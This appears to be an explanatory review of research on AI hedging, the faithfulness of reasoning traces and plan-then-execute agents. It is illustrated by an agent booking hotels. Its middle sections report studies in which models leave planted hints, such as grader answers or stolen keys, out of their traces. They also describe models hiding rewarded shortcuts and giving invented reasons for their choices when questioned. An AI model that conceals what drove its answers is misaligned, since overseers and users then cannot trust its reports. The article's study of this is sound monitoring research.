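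*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges in answers that models gave without being asked how sure they were. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. These rates imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. A user who double-checked only the hedged answers would check about 17 of the 100, catch 11 mistakes, and miss 33.

Some of those mistakes came from questions that left out necessary context, so the model had to guess what the user meant. In just 27 of 471 answers to such questions (5.7%), the model stated its assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

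Reasoning traces contain much more hesitation. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, collected 5,455 full traces and reasoning summaries from seven models that were answering multiple-choice questions. They compiled a list of hedging phrases for each model, along with a list of phrases that indicate checking, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". They then calculated a ratio for each text:

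Hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedging phrases ÷ (number of checking phrases + 1)

The ratio is high when the model expresses doubt and does little to resolve it. In the trace from the first Vienna booking, the agent wrote that the traveller could "probably" cancel and that the filter "may" cover only the hotel, then went ahead. If both words are on the list of hedges, the ratio is 2 ÷ (0 + 1) = 2. If the agent had added "let me check the terms", the ratio would have been 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.

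If one picks a correct and a wrong answer at random, the correct one has the lower ratio about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 77% for full traces and 73% for summaries. A similar test of hedges in the answers from *Wrong with Confidence* gave 56%. The confidence figures the models gave when asked were about as useful as the ratio, and combining the two raised the result to 79%.

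The clearest pattern was in texts without any hedging:

| Model | Text | Share with no hedging | Correct when there was no hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
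| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% (4 of 7) |
| All | | 25.4% | 96.1% |

Traces with hedging also led to the right answer about three times in four. The paper's figures imply that the models answered about 80% of all the questions correctly, and that hedging preceded about 95% of the wrong answers and about 70% of the correct ones.

Hesitation also means different things in different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged in nearly every summary, so a reader would learn almost nothing from one of its hedges. Half of the summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained no hedges, so one stands out more. An ordinary user would have to read many of a model's traces to learn its habits, and Pandey and colleagues needed a computer and 90 traces from each model to compile their lists. They did not test whether people who read the traces could use the signal.

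Some kinds of wording may indicate a mistake. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that tentative words such as "might" and "could", and phrases such as "I think", were more common in incorrect explanations of mathematics. But an expression of doubt, such as the word "wait", isn't proof that the model has found an error. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) identified cases where a model wrote something like "hmm" or "wait, maybe" with no contradiction or broken constraint to prompt it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) triggered a second look by adding "Wait, we need to reconsider" to the model's input after a first attempt.

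Some errors also come without signs of uncertainty. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) distinguishes failures where a model settles on a wrong path early from failures where it never settles on any path, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens rather than the doubts it writes down. If the written text follows the same pattern, a model that settles early will explain its wrong answer without hesitation, and readers will lose trust too late for it to help them.

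### When is lost trust useful?

Lower trust helps only if it changes what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked a model's claims about academic papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model significantly less with this interface than with the ordinary one, but the study detected no difference in how much they relied on the model. The sample was too small to rule out a modest change.

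If people do respond to doubt, its value depends on how much more often it appears with wrong outputs than with correct ones:

Odds of an error after doubt = odds of an error before × (share of wrong outputs with doubt ÷ share of correct outputs with doubt)

In Pandey and colleagues' data, about 95% of wrong traces contained a hedge, compared with about 70% of correct ones. If the chance of error is about 20% to begin with, seeing a hedge should raise a reader's estimate only to about 25%, while seeing no hedge should lower it to 4%. A reader of such traces would therefore gain more from relaxing when there is no hedge than from becoming suspicious when there is one. *Wrong with Confidence* found the opposite pattern in answers. A hedge raised the chance of error from 44% to 64%, but its absence lowered it only to 40%, so an answer that sounds sure needs almost as much checking as any other.

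The traveller can use hedging in the trace to decide what is worth checking. When the chance of a costly mistake was 5%, a check that would certainly catch it was worth about €14 to her. With the rates from Pandey and colleagues' data, the same check is worth about €18 after a trace with hedging and about €2 after a trace without any. This assumes that hedging predicts booking mistakes as well as it predicts wrong answers to exam questions.

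An AI's expressions of doubt can sometimes help users even when they appear at random, because they may prompt people to check. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people eight medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI less than a group that saw AI answers without such words (74.8% against 80.9%) and answered more questions correctly (72.8% against 63.9%). They also reported searching the web themselves more often when the AI expressed doubt (34.1%) than when it didn't (23.0%).

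However, people who had no AI did about as well, answering 74.2% correctly, so expressing doubt mostly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person doubt answered correctly 52.0% of the time if that answer expressed doubt and 43.6% if it didn't. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. These estimates are rough, but they imply that doubt expressed at random would lower accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For a group that saw impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like", the same calculation gives about 57%. Many current systems are more accurate than that on ordinary questions, so showing doubt is worthwhile for their users only if it tracks errors.

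## Does displayed reasoning reflect the real process, and how do users treat it when it does not?

A reader can react to a mistake or a doubt only if the trace contains it. If the booking agent chose a hotel because it came first in the search results, but the trace leaves this out, the traveller cannot tell why the agent chose it. Researchers can detect such cases by running the model again with one thing changed.

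### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness starts with a multiple-choice question. Researchers record the model's answer, then ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint:

Acknowledgement rate = switches where the trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

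According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion changed language models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

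Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that changed their answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The type of hint mattered too:

| What the hint claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged (strict score) | Acknowledged (looser score) |
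|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data include this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the strict score, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint for its answer. The looser score counted any trace with phrases such as "professor said", and a panel of three models judged the rest. The overall rate on the looser score was 82.6%. The two scores for the professor's hint suggest that nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half treated the opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention may be enough for a user, because she then knows there is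 something to check.

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A model's acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and scoring rule were used.

Some of the traces that don't acknowledge the hint may also come from runs where the hint had no effect. A model that is unsure of a question may change its answer whenever the wording changes, and sometimes pick the hinted answer by accident. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and the models switched to that answer in about 3% of runs, which gives a rough estimate of how often such accidents happen. If the same share switched by accident after the hint about an earlier conversation, accidents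 would make up nearly 30% of those 650 cases, and the strict acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Accidents would hardly affect the figure for unauthorized access, where the models switched in more than half of the runs.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress mentions of the hint, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter would omit the hint anyway. Young did not test whether the summaries that companies show users would mention the hint.

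### Changing the trace itself

Planted hints can show that a reasoning trace leaves something out. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether text in the trace affects the answer, and whether the model's later output mentions this effect.

Researchers asked three open-weight models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included a particular item in each list, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. One version gave a plausible reason to leave Einstein out, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. An extreme version gave the reason that he was human and the model hated humans. Finally, they asked the model why its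 list didn't mention Einstein.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, trace unaltered | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the expected item, plausible reason added | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Lists with the expected item, extreme reason added | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Model disclosed the plausible reason when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Model disclosed the extreme reason when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

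When an explicit instruction to avoid Einstein was added to the trace, he was missing from most lists, so text in a trace can change the answer. But that instruction is unusually forceful, and most sentences in an ordinary trace probably have much less effect.

When asked about the omission, the models usually gave a different reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The scoring was strict, since a reply counted as disclosure only if it repeated the added reason and presented it as the model's own.

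The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too low. The paper says the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but it counts 30,000 follow-ups, one for every altered trace. If they asked it every time, they were often asking DeepSeek-R1 to explain an omission it hadn't made. Excluding those cases would raise its disclosure rate to about 63% for plausible reasons, but only to 7% for extreme ones.

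The traveller could run into the same problem if she asks the agent after the booking why it chose her hotel. The agent may give a new reason even if the original one is in the trace, so the trace would be better evidence than the reply.

### What a trace does reveal

Traces can leave out influences on an answer, but a trace that doesn't acknowledge a hint is still some evidence, though not proof, that the hint didn't change the answer. In Young's experiment, the five hints in the table changed the answer in about 34% of runs. Suppose a reader knows that a question came with a hint and sees a trace that doesn't acknowledge it. If traces never acknowledge hints that had no effect, the chance that the hint changed the answer falls from 34% to about 14%. If half of the traces where the hint had no effect acknowledge it anyway, the chance falls to about 24%. The true figure is unknown because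 Young scored only traces where the model had switched to the hinted answer.

This calculation also assumes that the reader knows what to look for. The traveller would have to suspect that the order of the search results mattered before she could notice that the trace omits it.

Reasoning traces mention some influences more often than others. In Young's experiment, they mentioned the grader and the unauthorized access most often, which are the influences someone checking for cheating would most want to know about. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. However, when Yanda Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, fewer than 2% of the models' traces mentioned using them. Traces may therefore reveal least about shortcuts that training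 has rewarded.

A trace can also be useful even if it doesn't describe the process accurately. Pandey and colleagues found that the balance of hedging and checking phrases helped predict wrong answers. This works as long as the phrases appear more often before errors, whether or not they contribute to those errors.

### Right answers after wrong steps

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". Mazes provide some of their best evidence because a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained models on mazes, the paths through them, and the steps taken by A*, a standard search method for finding the shortest path. The models learned to write similar steps before giving a path.

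Valid working and correct paths were only loosely related. The researchers also trained models on working from different mazes, and these models found correct paths at least as often as before. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed matching and mismatched working. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern helps the model more than the meaning of the steps does.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment with questions about short texts. They trained small models on two-step traces, in which one step named the type of question and the other quoted the relevant fact. Some models learned from traces in which both steps were wrong but the final answer was right.

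| Correct answers after training on | Correct traces | Wrong traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, questions about events at the same time | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the same questions | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, questions from Bing searches | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |

Models trained on wrong traces did better in the first case and worse in the other two, but even in those two they answered many questions correctly. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it were right.

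These experiments are less informative about how to read a trace from a large reasoning model. The researchers taught their models a fixed format, and a model trained on irrelevant steps can learn to ignore the content of those steps. The models in Hao and colleagues' experiment had no such training and usually followed the content of the trace.

### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Even if the text in a trace affects the answer, readers may misjudge which parts did. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* with 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They used 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school maths problems.

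The researchers first tested which sentences affected later ones. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice, so any change came from the deletion. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new targets were. The researchers concluded that the target depended on the deleted sentence if the two versions were very different, and that it didn't if they were nearly the same. They left out borderline cases.

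Each participant answered 50 questions. Each question showed the maths problem and the trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to choose the only one whose deletion would change the target. As a clue, they saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres he runs (540). The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." These were the four options:

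| Option | Sentence in the trace |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The correct answer was C. When the researchers deleted it, the model instead began "So first, maybe I should find". C does not mention James, but it seems to have led the model to go through the facts one by one. B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number in the target sentence, but the model wrote much the same sentence without it, presumably because it could take the 60 metres from the problem itself.

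Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific background or more experience with AI did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

The overall average combines very different results for the two models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1's traces may be easier to understand, but the gap could also be due to which sentences were selected, because each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between questions. A different selection could also have changed the overall score.

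### Does the deleted sentence matter to the answer?

Levy and colleagues' test counts a sentence as important if deleting it changes the target sentence, even if the final answer stays the same. In another of their problems, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The model had already worked out the correct total of $64 when it wrote the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" The correct option was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." When that sentence was deleted, the model stated the total instead of questioning it.

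The opening sentence therefore affected whether the model paused to check, but the $64 was already there. The most popular choice was the sentence that calculated the $3 price of a discounted glass, which was wrong under the test's rules but better explains where the $64 came from.

The researchers counted only large differences in meaning, so a slight rewording of the target did not count. But a model can still reach the same answer in a different way. In a problem about a dance class, the original target divided 16 by 4, and the new one started to calculate 25% of 16, which gives the same result. The test can also miss the source of important information when that information appears twice, as the 60 metres did in the sprint problem.

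The models had solved all 15 problems correctly, and Levy and colleagues did not continue the altered traces to see whether any final answers changed. Their results show that people are poor at judging which sentences lead a model to write later ones, but not that people misunderstand why it answered 540 metres or $64. Researchers could test this by using harder problems, deleting sentences until some answers change, and asking people which deletions changed them.

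This distinction matters to someone using an agent. The traveller needs to know whether her agent chose the Saver rate because of her budget or because it wrongly treated that rate as cancellable, but she has little need to know which phrase led it to list the hotels' prices.

### Do readers notice unfaithful reasons?

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people headlines that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had suggested for news articles. Some came with an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false. When participants rated each response separately, these explanations made no significant difference to trust, and most people trusted the assistant whatever kind of response it gave.

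When participants ranked responses side by side, they trusted the ones with deliberately false explanations less than those with ordinary explanations, but more than a response that only claimed the model had thought carefully. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading replies when they have something to compare them with. But participants may simply have preferred the ordinary explanations because they made more sense, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't know whether those explanations were faithful. A chat assistant usually gives one reply at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to normal use than the rankings.

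Readers cannot observe how a model reached its answer, so they have to judge its reasons by how clear and plausible they are. Bhambri and colleagues measured these impressions with 100 people in four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of text with five questions and answers. The texts were DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of the traces, explanations based on the traces, or two-step traces that a simple set of rules had produced. Participants rated them on five-point scales:

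| | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Two-step trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Was consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The R1 traces were the hardest to follow, but three of the four models in the comparison answered most accurately after training on them. Training on the two-step traces gave the worst results. A developer who used one kind of trace for both training and display would therefore have to accept a worse model or a less readable display. Length may explain much of the difference in ratings, since the R1 traces were long and meandering and the two-step traces were very short.

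Bhambri and colleagues used the question about factual consistency to measure faithfulness, but an unfaithful trace can also be consistent with the facts. The ratings show which text people found convincing, not whether it was faithful.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues with difficult exam problems, people were most satisfied with an explanation that had no connection to the trace. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer:

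| | One-sided explanation | Two-sided explanation | Summary | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 83.0% | 72.4% | 64.0% | 56.5% |
| Answers accepted when rated helpful | 69.3% | 59.7% | 77.3% | 86.7% |
| Answers accepted when not rated helpful | 50.0% | 50.9% | 25.0% | 35.6% |

People found the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding DeepSeek-R1's process, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them without seeing that process. The explanations may have helped people understand how someone could reach the answer, which is easy to confuse with how R1 reached it.

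People were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't find the trace helpful. The paper's figures imply that they accepted about 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, and about 53% and 22% when they didn't. The experiment shows that a user's sense of having understood a trace is a poor reason to skip checking the answer, but it can't show that the feeling of being helped caused the mistakes, because someone who already believed an answer may have rated its trace more kindly.

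A product could warn users that a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. None of these four experiments compared people with and without such a warning. A warning would be most useful if it led people to check particular claims, but a general one doesn't identify which claims to check. People would also need to be able to check those claims, which most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not do.

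### Record or by-product?

Kambhampati and colleagues regard a trace as text that helps the model reach an answer but has no dependable meaning for users. Training usually rewards correct final answers without checking the steps, so it does not ensure that the steps are valid. Models also learn from human writing, which is enough to explain phrases such as "aha" or "wait a minute". The researchers see no reason to think that a model that writes "aha" has had anything like a person's sudden realization. The length of a trace can also be misleading. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for a space with no walls, where almost any search would be trivial.

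They accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but say users can't rely on this when deciding whether to trust an answer. They recommend checking the answer itself. They also say traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers, but the experiment they cite doesn't support this. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers about as often with a trace as without one.

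Others see traces as imperfect but informative. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a trace can be useful for monitoring without exactly matching the model's internal computation, as long as it is related to the behaviour people want to detect. The hint experiments support this view, since most traces in Young's study acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. So does Hao and colleagues' finding that changing a trace can change the answer, which suggests that the model sometimes uses the trace to reach its answer.

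Both positions allow people to use a trace without believing everything in it. They differ mainly over whether a reader can treat a stated reason as the real one. The hint experiments suggest that a stated reason is often genuine but may not be the only one, so a trace is more useful for raising concerns than for ruling them out. The booking agent's doubt about the cancellation filter gives the traveller good reason to check the hotel's terms, whether or not that doubt affected the booking. If the trace had shown no doubt, she still couldn't conclude from it that she can cancel.

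Faithful reasoning matters more when a user wants to change how the agent behaves. If the agent keeps choosing the first hotel in the search results but always explains its choice by price and distance, she might give it a stricter budget, which wouldn't address the real cause. She could find that cause by reordering the results and seeing whether the agent's choice changes, much as researchers test a model by planting a hint in its prompt.

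Kambhampati and colleagues exclude an agent's tool calls and tool results from their criticism, because these have a meaning outside the model. If the agent writes in its trace that it checked the cancellation terms, the traveller can look in the log to see whether it opened the page.

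## What happens when an agent shows its plan before acting?

A user can read an agent's plan before the agent pays for anything, and later compare the plan with what the agent did. If the traveller spots a mistake in the plan, she can correct it with a minute of editing instead of paying €276 later. This only works if she can recognise a bad plan and the agent follows the plan she approved.

### From plan to action

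Many agents use a procedure called plan-then-execute:

1. The model turns the request into a list of steps.
2. The user reads the list, edits it if necessary and approves it.
3. The agent turns the first step into an action, usually a call to an outside program with specific values filled in, such as the hotel, the dates and the rate.
4. The user may approve the action, correct it or replace it with another.
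5. The agent carries out the action, shows the result and goes on to the next step.

Systems differ in how often they stop for the user. Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code, doesn't act until the user accepts its plan. After that, it asks for approval only before actions that may be harmful or hard to undo. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. The system uses a language model to classify uncertain cases, such as clicking a button. If it can't continue with the plan, it drafts a new one, which the user must also approve.

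### Everyday tasks with good and flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this procedure with 248 people recruited through an online platform. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model by then. The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the agent's plans, one could approve or correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither.

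People in a pilot study had rated three of the tasks as riskier: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The agent's plans for these three tasks each contained a flaw. Its plans for the less risky tasks (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan) were correct. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality.

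The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5. They asked participants whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. They counted a participant's trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower.

These results are for the two groups that could not approve individual actions. The trust figures for flawed plans follow from the paper's calibration scores.

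| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result | Average plan score when users could edit | Correct result when users could edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 89% | 0% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Pay credit card bill | 3.0 | 79% | 78% | 2.9 | 66% |
| Book television repair | 3.0 | 90% | 44% | 2.7 | 36% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 94% | 95% | 4.3 | 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 87% | 98% | 4.6 | 92% |
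| Plan trip to Japan | 5.0 | 81% | 6% | 4.7 | 3% |

In the two groups that could not edit plans, participants trusted flawed plans as often as good ones. The rate was 87% for both, giving a d' (a measure of how well people tell two things apart) of 0. Being able to edit didn't help, since trust matched the plan's score about half the time in all four groups. He et al. attribute this to the plans' plausibility, because even the flawed ones were neatly organised and covered most of the request. Participants also had little reason to check carefully, as the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was only 5p.

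However, a plan's score was a poor predictor of the result. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, but 78% of the automatic runs still counted as correct. The Japan plan was perfect, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A participant who trusted both plans was therefore marked wrong about the credit card plan, which usually worked, and right about the Japan plan, which almost never did.

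If a reader had agreed with the researchers about every plan, the plans she trusted in the group with no involvement would have led to a correct result 66% of the time, and the plans she distrusted 41% of the time. The experiment shows that people failed to spot the flaws, but spotting them would have been less useful for predicting the outcome than the calibration scores suggest.

### A plan that lost a transaction

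In the currency task, the user asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps: logging in to the account and conducting the transactions. Under the second step, the plan listed both transactions with the right amounts.

A human assistant could have followed this plan without trouble. But the agent turned each main step into only one action, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. To prevent this, participants had to split the second step in two. The tutorial had explained the rule, and participants could reopen the instructions at any time.

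Among people who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% ended up with both transactions, compared with none of those who couldn't. This is the experiment's clearest example of users repairing a bad plan, though most people who could edit it still lost a transaction.

Participants were more likely to notice the problem after the agent had acted. In the group with no involvement, 89% trusted the plan, but only 52% trusted the execution. The plan mentioned both transactions the user had asked for, but after the execution she could see that only one had taken place.

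This flaw depends on the one-action rule, and other agents can take several actions for one step. But plans written in ordinary language can still leave users unsure what an agent will do. When the traveller's agent proposes to "book the cheapest pair", she can't tell whether it will compare only refundable rates. He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step. If the traveller saw "Saver rate, €138, non-refundable" beside the booking step, she could correct the step without knowing how the agent interprets plans.

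### How editing made good plans worse

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On average, their changes lowered the quality of all three correct plans and of the television repair plan. In the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not approve actions.

The paper doesn't trace this damage to particular edits, but judging by the plans, participants may have deleted details the agent needed. The agent relied on some lines of the plan for the values in its actions. In the alarm plan, for example, one line was an instruction to get the information for the alarm the agent had to cancel, with the time and day in brackets. Such lines can look like padding, and one participant complained that the plans were far too detailed. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, and deleting a step also removed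 everything listed under it.

A plan can also get worse even when the user's correction is right, because the agent may apply it badly. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (Zeyu He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers deliberately broke correct plans and gave a model instructions for repairing them. On school maths problems, the resulting plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% of the time when it saw and rewrote just the part that needed fixing. For plans with a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%.

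In this test, rewriting only one part of the plan left the rest unchanged, but the repaired steps were often connected incorrectly. A user who asks for a small change may therefore have to check more than the step she commented on.

### Approving each action

In He and colleagues' experiment, people who could approve individual actions chose before each one whether to let the agent proceed, give it feedback, or pick a different action and fill in the details themselves. Nearly all of them (114 of 124) intervened at least once.

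Approving actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent's mistake was in the action, not the plan. When people could not edit the plan, approving actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. More than three-quarters of those who could approve actions still got a wrong result, even though the request stated what the itinerary had to include.

Across all six tasks, involvement made little difference:

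| | Could not approve actions | Could approve actions |
|---|---|---|
| Could not edit the plan | 54% correct | 53% correct |
| Could edit the plan | 47% correct | 56% correct |

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building secure agents, cites this experiment in recommending that the agent plan alone and the user supervise the execution. The experiment gives this advice some support, since editing made good plans worse and approving actions helped with the Japan trip. But overall, supervising only the execution did no better than leaving the agent alone (53% against 54%).

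The group that could do both had the highest accuracy, but its lead was small and statistically unreliable. The paper also gives a higher figure of 58% for this group, but that figure excludes tasks where editing had made the plan worse, so it leaves out some of the harm caused by involvement.

People also found the work more demanding when they were involved, and those who took part in a stage were less confident about that stage. But their trust was no better calibrated, meaning they were no better at telling good plans from bad.

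### Choosing between two plans

Earlier research on unmanned vehicles is more favourable to showing people an agent's plans. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants acted as operators directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant used three versions of the display, which revealed different amounts about the agent.

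This experiment belongs to a research programme based on Jessie Chen's scheme for what an agent should show its operator. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) summarises tests of two interfaces from the programme, one for managing a team of robotic vehicles and one for soldiers working with a ground robot. When the interfaces showed more, people and agents performed better together, and people trusted the agent more appropriately.

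Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that the benefits didn't necessarily require more effort, and that adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), another evaluation of a vehicle interface, showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, but operators performed better.

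The results may differ from those for the everyday tasks because people had to do different things. Someone with two plans for the same mission can compare them directly, for example by checking which vehicle would arrive first. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had only one plan and had to work out for themselves what was wrong with it. That is especially hard when something is missing, and omissions were the errors that Park and colleagues' participants noticed least. A second plan can reveal an omission in the first. If one plan for the Vienna trip includes "check that the rate itself is refundable" and the other doesn't, the traveller knows what to ask about.

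The vehicles' plans were probably also easier to interpret, because an instruction to send a particular vehicle to a particular place is more specific than "book hotels". A language model's plan has to guide the agent as well as inform readers, which is why the alarm plan contained lines that looked useless to them.

Professional experience is a less likely explanation, because Mercado and colleagues' participants only played the role of operators. But nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and the older evidence is limited. In a technical report, DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted only five studies that had varied how much an agent revealed. Researchers could test whether comparing plans helps by repeating the currency task with two plans, one that combines the transactions and one that separates them.

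### Planning together with newer agents

More recent systems let people and agents develop a plan together, but their evaluations measure users' preferences more than the correctness of the results. Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor in which researchers can edit an agent's plan, assign some steps to themselves, correct the result of one step and then rerun the later ones. Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and a chat assistant built on the same agent to work on open questions from their own projects.

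Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat assistant, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5. But they rated the two equally useful (3.5), and the study found no significant difference in ease of use. The study did not measure accuracy. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps that Cocoa completed.

Participants also spent 34% of their time inspecting results in Cocoa, compared with 54% in the chat assistant, and more time working on the results (15% against 3%). Feng and colleagues see these differences as a move from passive reading to active involvement. But participants may also have checked less carefully, and the study can't rule this out because it didn't use material with known errors.

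Mozannar and colleagues measured the accuracy of an agent, Magentic-UI, with a language model playing the user. The agent completed 30.3% of 162 tasks alone and 51.9% with the simulated user's help. The tasks required work such as searching the web and reading files. However, the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each task, and it supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. The result shows that a well-informed user can help an agent, but not that real users can find the flaws in its plans.

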